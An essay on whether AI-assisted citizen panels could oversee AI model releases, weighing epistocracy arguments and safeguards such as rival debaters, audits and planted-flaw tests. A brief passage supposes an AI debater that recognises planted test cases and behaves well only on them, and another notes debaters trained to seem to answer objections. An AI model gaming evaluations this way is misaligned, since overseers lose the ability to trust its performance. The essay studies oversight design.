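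In American jury trials, the lawyers on both sides can challenge jurors. AI debaters have no such right, so they can't protect against a builder that influences who judges. A builder that ran the entrance test for panel members could favour people who tend to trust machines. More plausibly, it might offer to save the panel's time with a model that predicts members' answers and sends them only the questions it is unsure about. The model would then answer most questions in the panel's place, giving whoever trained it most of the panel's authority.

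The same answers can produce opposite verdicts, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose the safety case rests on five lines of evidence, and 55 per cent of the panel accepts each of the first three while 30 per cent accepts each of the other two. If the rule requires majority support for most of the lines, the panel approves the release, because three of the five have it. If the rule requires average acceptance above half, the panel refuses, because the average is 45 per cent.

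Designers of online voting-advice tools make similar choices. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes an analysis of data from the Swiss tool Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and how to measure similarity substantially changed the recommendations. The debaters have no part in this step either. But if organisers publish the rule before the vote and the answers after it, any member can check the arithmetic, so abuse is much easier to catch here than in the training of a debater.

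Finally, somebody has to decide whether the verdict is binding. If the company may treat a refusal as advice, it can release the model regardless of what the debate revealed.

### Trusting what one cannot check

Panel members therefore need reasons from outside the debate to trust their tools. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the person could not follow them. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each knows the result partly by trusting the others. He concluded that relying on someone else is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself. By that standard, the panel can depend on others and still be competent. But the physicists knew something about their colleagues, who would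 have risked their careers by inventing data, whereas the panel may be relying on a company that wants a particular verdict.

Alvin Goldman examined the harder case in *Experts* (2001), where two experts disagree and a novice has to choose between them. A judge in an AI debate is in the same position. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two by qualified people, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

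Debate mainly supplies arguments. Goldman accepts that a novice often cannot judge their content, but thinks the novice may be able to see whether one expert answers the other's objections. Training a system to win debates rewards it for appearing to answer objections, so this sign is less reliable for AI debaters than for people who have never practised. The agreement of others helps only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them add no evidence beyond his word. Kohli's nine AI judges had a milder form of this problem, since together they were worth about two independent judges.

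Goldman has more hope for track records, because people can sometimes check an expert's prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. The panel can check a company's earlier safety cases in a similar way. If the company argued that a model could not cause a certain kind of harm and people later used the model to cause it, the panel can take that into account without knowing any chemistry.

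Even if the tools are reliable, their builders may gain power over public decisions without having to answer to the public. Every democracy delegates some decisions to people with more time or knowledge, and this is compatible with self-government when those people have to answer for how they use their power. Ministers answer to parliaments and voters, but a tool builder normally answers to its owners and customers. A few companies make the most capable systems, so one company's choices could affect many public decisions at once. In elections, competition partly corrects such an advantage, since a party that loses to a new technique can copy it for the next campaign. A citizen panel with a single supplier has no rival to provide that correction. Taking part in government also teaches people how to govern, and panel members who only approve what an AI system has prepared may never learn enough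 to challenge it.

### Specialists would use the same tools

The builder's power is a reason to worry about panels of specialists as well as panels of citizens, so it does not by itself favour epistocracy, or rule by experts. Specialists would also need machines to get through the safety case, with the same sources, summaries and rules about when to stop splitting questions, so the builder could determine their verdict in much the same ways.

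The epistocrat can answer that specialists are harder to fool. A virologist who has read an important study may notice that a summary leaves it out, while a lay member who has never heard of the study would not. This advantage is real but limited, because nobody can notice the absence of something that no specialist knows yet.

It also does not require giving specialists the vote. Suppose five specialists in the relevant field read the summary, and each independently has an even chance of noticing the missing study. The chance that at least one of them notices is 97 per cent, whether they sit on the deciding board or testify before a lay panel, provided they can read the material and speak freely. Specialists in AI are more likely than residents chosen by lot to have worked for the builder, or to hope to, so a panel that calls them as witnesses should ask about their connections.

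### Safeguards and the expertise they need

Using debaters from rival companies would expose many omissions particular to one company, but it would not make the contest even. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. They found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Organisers could hold each debate twice and have the systems switch sides, so each side has the more persuasive system once. That would require engineers who can run two companies' systems under identical rules.

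A competitor also gains if the panel delays another company's model, so its debater has a strong incentive to attack weaknesses specific to that model. It has much less reason to raise a weakness that every company's testing shares, because the same objection would count against its own next release. The Japanese test suggests that rivals can also share blind spots without colluding, since models from different companies recommended the same party.

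Citizens could choose their own advisers instead. Hall has built a prototype in which users write the principles that an AI voting adviser must follow, then change them and see how the advice changes. This shows users how much a builder's hidden instructions could matter. A commenter on his post objected that most voters have not thought through enough issues to write such principles, and suggested that the adviser ask questions to draw out their views.

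People may also choose the wrong adviser. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system that argued for or against it. They rated the systems that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more after using them. A panel that picked the adviser it liked best might therefore pick the one that misled it. Later corrections undid the effect, so a second adviser is still useful after the first has misled people. Instructing the system to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting the theories, but users cannot normally see whether a builder has done this. Panel members could choose without technical skill if somebody tested the advisers first. Unions, patients' groups or consumer associations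 could do the testing if they employed people who know how to evaluate AI systems.

Open-weight debaters, whose internal parameters anyone can download, would let outsiders run the same system the panel used and look for subjects it avoids. Nobody could secretly replace the system halfway through a case, because others would hold copies. Examining it would take machine-learning researchers and enough computing power to run it. But the company could also download the debater chosen to challenge its safety case, and test versions of the case until one won. To make this harder, organisers could keep several open debaters in reserve and draw one by lot after the company had submitted its case.

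Organisers could build the track record that Goldman recommends by mixing in safety cases with planted flaws and checking whether the challenger finds them. If a challenger misses one flaw in twenty, organisers need 59 planted cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail at least once. If it misses one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. An AI system can work through that many, but specialists would have to write convincing cases with hidden flaws and keep them secret. They can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, and a system that recognises the planted cases could behave well on those alone. Developers face the same difficulties when they test a model for dangerous abilities.

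Published protocols would let outsiders examine the question, the rules for splitting it, the speaking order and the way votes combine. Statisticians and voting theorists could check the counting rules, and interested members of the public could follow much of the rest. Researchers could find the weaknesses in Smartvote because they had its data. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that voting-advice tools such as the Dutch StemWijzer also explain how they reach their results. But publishing a protocol does little to explain the behaviour of a trained model, which even its builder may not understand. Atkinson and Saproza fully controlled the prompt they gave Gemini and still could not trace the source of its preference for the AfD.

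Outside auditors can find such biases without an explanation. The Dutch authority detected the pattern by giving invented profiles to ordinary chatbots and comparing the results with two established voting tools, and it called on providers to prevent the use of their systems for voting advice. Partly because of that work, the Dutch government has since opened talks with companies that offer language models. No established tool can supply the right answer for a safety case, but an auditor could change one irrelevant detail at a time, such as the company's name or the order of the evidence, and see whether the debaters or a practice panel respond differently. Auditors need to understand experiments as well as AI, and they need a legal right to examine the exact version the panel will use. An auditor who depends on the company for access or fees has some of the same problems as the panel.

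These measures all concern the tools, while *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the power to decide. Its Democracy Levels framework describes how far an organisation such as an AI company has handed a decision to a democratic process. The levels would apply to the release panel as follows.

| Level | What the democratic process does | The release decision |
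|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company releases the model when it chooses |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The company calls a panel when it wants one, sets the question and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Specifies the decision, subject to a veto | The verdict stands unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | The company must follow the verdict |
| 4 | Starts automatically | Every new model that meets a stated condition goes to a panel |
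| 5 | Also governs the process | Democratic bodies decide when panels sit and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with public input to its model's constitution at the step from level 0 to level 1. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts (level 4) but only advises on broader policies (level 1). The board was not designed to represent the public.

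A panel at level 4 could have a binding vote on every release and still use the debaters, sources and splitting rules that the company supplied. Most of the tool builder's power comes from control over how the process works, and democratic bodies gain that control only at level 5. Ovadya and colleagues partly address this with a separate "system card", which includes questions about whether participants are well informed, how open the process is to manipulation, and whether outsiders can verify it. The tool builder's control would show up in the answers about manipulation and verification, which somebody with technical knowledge would have to supply. Lawyers would have to draft the commitments that bind the company, and people experienced in running citizens' assemblies would have to organise the panels.

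Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process can bind an organisation to a poor decision. The warning applies strongly to AI assistance, because a binding verdict makes control of the panel's tools more valuable. A public authority could therefore begin at level 2 and give the veto to an independent body instead of the company. It could record each panel's verdict, publish the reasons for every veto, and compare both with what is later learned about the model. Several years of these records would give citizens evidence about the tools to weigh for themselves before the verdicts become binding.

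## If the assistance worked, would the case for epistocracy disappear?

Suppose those records show that, over several years, panels of residents with AI assistance find most of the flaws that organisers plant in safety cases and approve few of the flawed cases. That would refute the competence argument if citizens only have to be good enough. If power should instead go to whoever would judge best, the argument survives, but it may then favour rule by AI over rule by human experts.

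### What competence consists of

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan calls it unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or morally unreasonable way. The principle therefore applies to each decision as well as to the people who make it. A jury that has judged every other case carefully still wrongs the one defendant whose case it decides on a whim. A release panel with an excellent record would also violate the principle if it approved a model without following the debate.

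Each of Brennan's three bad juries lacks a different part of competence in this sense. The first ignores the trial and so lacks knowledge, the second believes conspiracy theories and so reasons badly, and the third convicts out of prejudice and so lacks good faith. In an interview with the journalist Sean Illing, Brennan said that anyone who exercises power over others must use it in good faith as well as competently.

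Debate and amplification could supply much of the knowledge and part of the reasoning that oversight requires. They also reduce the attention needed to review a safety case, but no tool can make a bored member concentrate for the few hours the review still takes.

Assistance cannot make members vote in good faith. A debater may refute a claim that a prejudiced member relies on, but a member who owns shares in the company can understand the whole debate and still vote for her own profit. Epistocracy does not solve this problem either. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that an examination can identify some features of a competent voter but cannot test whether someone is motivated to vote morally, which is also part of competence. Organisers can exclude people with a financial interest from a panel of citizens or specialists, but beyond that both kinds of panel depend on their members'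 honesty.

### Good enough, or best available?

Two readings of the competence argument lead to different conclusions about an assisted panel. The invented figures below give the chance that one person judges a disputed safety claim correctly.

| | Lay people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 70% |
| Assisted | 75% | 90% |

On the threshold reading, anyone competent enough may decide. Suppose the bar is 70 per cent, which experts just reach without help and lay people do not. With help, both groups clear it, so competence no longer gives a reason to exclude lay people. On the comparative reading, whoever would decide best should decide, which still favours experts because they remain 15 points ahead when both groups have help.

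Most of Brennan's argument fits the threshold reading. He wants to restrict the vote to sufficiently competent citizens, and relies on his "anti-authority tenet", which holds that ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness justifies withholding power from people. He also insists that doing better than random is not enough, so his bar is above 50 per cent, though he gives no figure. But he also argues in the same paper that a restricted electorate would probably produce better policies. That argument compares two systems, so it would still apply after citizens had cleared the bar. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, defines epistocracy comparatively, as rule by "those who know best".

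The standard of competence may also rise. Brennan defends his principle partly by arguing that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, and whether a risk is undue depends on how easily someone could have avoided it. Treating an infection without antibiotics is usually negligent today, though it was not in 1900. If assisted experts are wrong one time in ten and assisted citizens one time in four, the people harmed by the extra mistakes could call the risk undue, even if the citizens pass a test that once seemed strict enough.

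Pushed that far, the threshold reading becomes the comparative one, which has consequences few people would accept. A judge slightly more accurate than juries would have to replace them, and a panel of excellent specialists would have to give way to any marginally better one. Equal say would count for nothing against even a tiny difference in accuracy. A more plausible epistocrat would weigh the size of that difference against the other things people value in deciding together.

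In the invented figures, assisted lay people make 250 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and assisted experts make 100. Panels can reduce that difference. If five assisted lay people err independently, their majority verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, as often as one assisted expert. With eleven, it is right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for five assisted experts. But if the members all rely on the same AI system, their mistakes will not be independent, and much of this gain will disappear.

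### Would assistance narrow the gap?

In the table, assistance halves lay people's errors and cuts experts' errors by two-thirds. The gap between the two groups falls from 20 points to 15, but lay people go from making about 1.7 times as many mistakes as experts to making 2.5 times as many. An experimenter could report that the gap had narrowed or that it had widened, depending on which measure they used.

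The number of extra mistakes matters more than the ratio to the people who live with the decisions. Choosing citizens over experts leads to 200 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions without assistance and 150 with it. By that measure, assistance weakens the case for experts, but by less than the citizens' improvement might suggest.

The existing studies give only hints about real people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people with mistaken beliefs most, and in Atkinson and Saproza's, Gemini's voting advice helped people with little interest in politics most. Both results suggest that assistance helps most where people know least, but the studies compare members of the public with one another, not with specialists. Specialists might gain more than citizens from a debate about chemistry, because they could check more of a critic's claims.

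To find out, researchers would need to give the same questions to four groups: citizens and specialists, each with and without help. If the table's figures were correct, detecting the five-point change in the gap would take roughly 2,300 independent judgements from each group (for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level). Few fields have that many specialists willing to take part, so each would have to judge many questions. The questions would also have to be hard, because if assisted specialists got nearly all of them right, their scores would have little room to rise.

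The gap could also close because everyone stopped judging. If the AI system is right 95 per cent of the time and specialists and citizens all copy it, both groups score 95, though neither is overseeing anything. Overseers are there to catch the system's errors, so researchers should score separately the questions it gets wrong. Total scores can hide a large difference on those questions. If specialists catch a third of the errors and citizens catch none, the specialists' total is less than two points higher.

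### Unused tools, expert choices and emergencies

A defender of epistocracy can accept that assistance works and still object that citizens who could use it to become competent will not do so. This is a strong objection to holding a referendum on each release, but a weaker one to a panel, whose organisers can replace anyone who does not attend. Requiring panel members to complete the sessions before voting does make power depend slightly on competence. But anyone chosen by the lottery could meet this requirement, and Brennan points out that all modern democracies are already weakly epistocratic in this way, because they exclude children as incompetent.

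Another objection is that people need expertise to choose good tools, so experts would rule indirectly. This is partly true, since citizens cannot inspect a trained model. But *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* draws on Alfred Moore's distinction between knowledge of what is good for the community and the more limited knowledge that serves it. In Moore's example, a general knows how to go to war but not whether to. Similarly, an engineer may know how to test an AI debater but not how much risk a town should accept from a new model.

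Brennan's own proposals include an epistocratic council whose members qualify by examination, with every citizen having an equal vote on which competences the examination should test. According to Vandamme, Brennan thinks this could work because it is much easier to identify criteria of expertise than to identify the best experts. If citizens can set the criteria for their rulers, they can presumably also set them for AI tools, for example by requiring a debater to find nineteen out of twenty planted flaws. Specialists would still have to carry out the tests, and citizens would need some independent check on the results.

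Secrecy is a harder problem. A safety case may describe how a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. If each reader has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is nearly 10 per cent with a hundred readers and 0.5 per cent with five. This is a good reason to keep the group small, but it doesn't require specialists. Five residents chosen by lot could take the same oath of secrecy, and could do less harm with the information than five biologists. They could check the secret steps on behalf of the full panel, which would judge everything else.

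Urgency favours experts more clearly. If there is no time for a debate, the unaided row of the table applies, where experts meet the bar and lay people do not. Somebody has to be able to shut down a dangerous system within minutes. The democratic answer is to decide in advance who holds that power, for how long, and on what grounds, and to have a panel review each use of it. This works better for shutdowns than for urgent releases, because people can reverse a mistaken shutdown but cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

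### When the best judge is a machine

The comparative reading favours experts only if nothing else judges better than they do. If an AI system working alone were right 95 per cent of the time in the invented example, it would have the same claim over assisted experts, who are right 90 per cent of the time, as those experts have over citizens. In Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar technologies, AI models that answered directly already did much better than people who had read a debate. No specialists took part, but a specialist in one of the ten technologies would not necessarily have known much about the other nine.

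Some people would welcome AI rule. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 per cent of respondents in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. Respondents were judging a hypothetical, and most people had not yet used a capable chatbot.

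An epistocrat who prefers human experts can object that nobody knows how often an AI system is right on questions that no person can answer. That is a serious doubt, but it also applies to assisted experts, because much of their accuracy comes from the same systems. The epistocrat might instead argue that people should be accountable to other people, or that humans should make their own most important decisions. Those are good reasons, but they have nothing to do with competence, and they support citizens at least as much as experts. On the threshold reading, the AI system's score doesn't matter, because assisted citizens meet the threshold regardless of what else does.

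Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, looks for what is wrong with epistocracy in general by imagining an AI system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to such a system. For example, critics worry that an educated elite would favour its own class, but an AI system does not belong to a class, although it may have absorbed biases from its training data.

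Donahue argues that the fundamental flaw of epistocracy is that no form of it gives a people, as a collective, enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still lead admirable lives under AI rule. But if a country abolished an unjust practice because its AI ruler ordered it to, its citizens could not claim the decision as something they had done together, even though the new law would be just.

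The main strength of this objection is that it does not weaken as AI improves. How much weight it deserves depends on the decision. If the question is whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the people at risk would reasonably prefer a correct answer to a collective achievement. But when a society is deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for cheaper medicines, and who should bear it, people have reason to want to reach the answer together, and an answer from a machine would take that away. A panel can claim some achievement if it hears a debate and argues about the result, but very little if it only signs the AI system's verdict.

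### Whether deferring ends self-government

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has the most developed account of what people lose when they defer. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to political systems that require "blind deference", which means deferring to someone without any reason to expect that they will decide as you would have if you had thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly.

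Lafont distinguishes this from knowing nothing about a subject. A citizen who understands no chemistry can leave a technical decision to others without losing control, provided she has reason to think they will decide as she would if she were properly informed. The fact that a judge is more likely to be right does not give her that reason, because the judge may have different values and priorities. Freely choosing to defer does not solve the problem either. Lafont compares it to authorising a dictator whom the citizens may dismiss later, which would not make their country a democracy in the meantime.

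A panel that adopted an AI system's verdict only because the system had an excellent record would therefore be deferring blindly. Debate could in theory do better, because doubly-efficient debate aims at the verdict people would reach with enough time and care, which is close to Lafont's test. If the panel has good evidence that the method works, its deference is not blind.

The difficulty is greater for everyone outside the panel. Lafont argues that citizens who must accept the decisions of a random sample are deferring just as blindly. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she classes both rule by lottery and epistocracy as rule by a minority. On her view, a randomly chosen panel with a binding vote on releases takes self-government away from the rest of the public, however competent its members become.

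*Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin, 2020) argues that there are many reasonable positions between endorsing every law and deferring blindly. Goodin imagines a citizen who accepts a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way as often as possible. Lafont agrees that this citizen does not defer blindly. A large random panel might give most citizens a similar reason for trust, since its verdict estimates what the whole public would decide after hearing the same debate. But a citizen who believes that no benefit justifies any added risk of mass death would not have that reason. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about government by lottery, would let citizens nominate candidates and then draw the panel from those with the most nominations, so that the public kept some power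 over who decides.

Lafont's own solution is for citizens who force a policy on others to give them reasons that engage with their actual views, even views that seem plainly wrong. She would rather have citizens' panels inform public debate than make binding decisions, and in an interview for 3:16 AM's *The Crisis of Democracy* she calls the long participatory road the only one to better political outcomes. For model releases, this would mean publishing the panel's debates so that outsiders could challenge them. The public can read and argue about a dispute that ends in one short step, but not a bare verdict from an AI system. But this process is slow, and a country could not hold a full national debate over every new model.

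Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) recall in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, provides a further test of Lafont's account. In the story, a computer studies everything humanity has produced, interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. Suppose such a machine accurately predicted what citizens would decide on reflection, and they had good evidence that it did. They would have reason to expect its decisions to match their own, so their deference would not be blind, yet none of them would have taken part in governing.

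Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that something would be lost even if an AI system could identify citizens' judgements, because democracy is also a process of collective decision in which people exercise agency and are accountable for the result. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of opinion as a compass that shows possible directions, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. They fear that people will mistake the summaries for the collective judgement itself.

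In another paper, Estlund doubts that any democratic arrangement can avoid ruling people against their will. If he is right, citizens who lose a vote are also subject to someone else's decision, and self-government is a matter of degree. The degree still matters, because the losers of a vote had a share in the power that defeated them and can try again, while people under an AI ruler could at most try to persuade it.

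### Objections that never depended on ignorance

Many democrats answer epistocrats by denying that political questions have correct answers, or that some people know more of them than others. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive. He instead rejects the inference from superior knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers an imagined proposal to give economists extra votes. He argues that other citizens could reasonably doubt that economists' training makes them better rulers, and that such doubts defeat the proposal even if they are mistaken.

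Brennan avoids the fallacy because he argues only that incompetent people should not rule. An epistocrat who wanted to exclude competent, assisted citizens because experts know more would commit it.

Estlund's standard is very demanding because it requires that nobody could reasonably reject the basis for distributing power. Brennan points out that voting ages fail it, since any line between childhood and adulthood will seem arbitrary to some reasonable person. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund concedes that excluding children is an important challenge to his argument. The standard may also count against citizens' panels. If specialists would make far fewer fatal mistakes, someone living near a laboratory could reasonably reject a system that chose citizens as judges instead.

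Critics also doubt that people who pass a competence test would use their power well. Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the demographic objection. They say democratic theorists widely regard it as one of two decisive objections to epistocracy, the other being reasonable disagreement about who is superior. In Estlund's version, education may make people wiser, but the educated may also share some feature that cancels the benefit. For instance, if they were more racist than other people, giving them extra votes could produce worse laws.

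Suppose a town of 10,000 adults uses an exam on machine learning to decide who may vote on AI releases. Of the 200 who work in the AI industry, 150 pass, and so do 150 of the other 9,800. Half of the qualified voters come from an industry that employs 2 per cent of the town. If 80 per cent of industry workers and 40 per cent of everyone else favour a release, it wins 60 per cent of the qualified vote, although only 41 per cent of the town supports it. The 300 may understand the safety case better than their neighbours. Giving their neighbours better tools would not correct the result, because the exam has changed whose attitude to risk counts. Ingham and Wiens argue more generally in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate.

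The obvious remedy is to adjust the sample so that industry workers make up 2 per cent of the voters. Estlund expects critics to reply that the remaining voters may be unrepresentative in ways nobody can measure, such as their enthusiasm for technology, or in ways nobody has thought of. He argues that such suspicions are not unreasonable, given how past rulers have used claims of superiority. But it is easy to raise them about any group of people, and *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* extends the question to democracies. The suspicions also apply to a citizens' panel, because if half of the people drawn by lot decline to serve, those who accept may differ from the rest in ways nobody can measure.

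Whoever decides which people are competent could also abuse that power. Literacy tests in the American South kept Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests. Brennan admits that a governing party could use a competence exam to disqualify its opponents, and that interest groups would fight to control the agency that ran it. He thinks public vigilance might limit the damage, and suggests trying an exam first in one American state with little corruption.

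*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* describes a subtler form of abuse. After the abolition of slavery, critics of an educational qualification for voters argued that it would give states a reason to keep formerly enslaved people uneducated. People in power can keep their advantage without malice, by leaving unequal schools as they are. Unlike children, who reach the voting age whatever adults do, people excluded for ignorance may stay ignorant because of decisions in which they had no vote.

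AI assistance would strengthen an epistocracy's incentive to keep citizens from becoming competent. If citizens become competent by using certain tools, whoever controls access to the tools can also control who counts as competent. A board of experts with the final say over AI releases would have little reason to pay for AI debaters that made the public as competent as the board, and could then cite the public's poor judgement as a reason to keep its power.

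Exclusion can also make decisions worse. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, draws on María Pía Méndez to describe the worry that well-informed rulers who are similar to one another would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want. *Rethinking* defends a modest principle that people should take part in deliberation about their own interests, even if they are not always the best judges of them. It adds that privileged groups tend to avoid learning about the disadvantages of others, and that officially labelling people incompetent would make them easier to ignore even when they spoke. Vandamme argues that a good decision must choose suitable means and not favour some groups arbitrarily, and that rulers who answer to everyone have more reason to be impartial in this way.

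These arguments support giving citizens a voice more clearly than giving them votes. Estlund observes that a wise elite could listen gratefully to a public discussion and then vote by itself. He also recalls Aristotle's view that even the wisest person usually decides better with others, except where one person is so much wiser that consultation adds nothing. A superhuman AI system might fit that exception on questions of chemistry. It would still have to learn from the residents which risks they were willing to bear, and if it could overrule their answer, they could not make it act on what they said.
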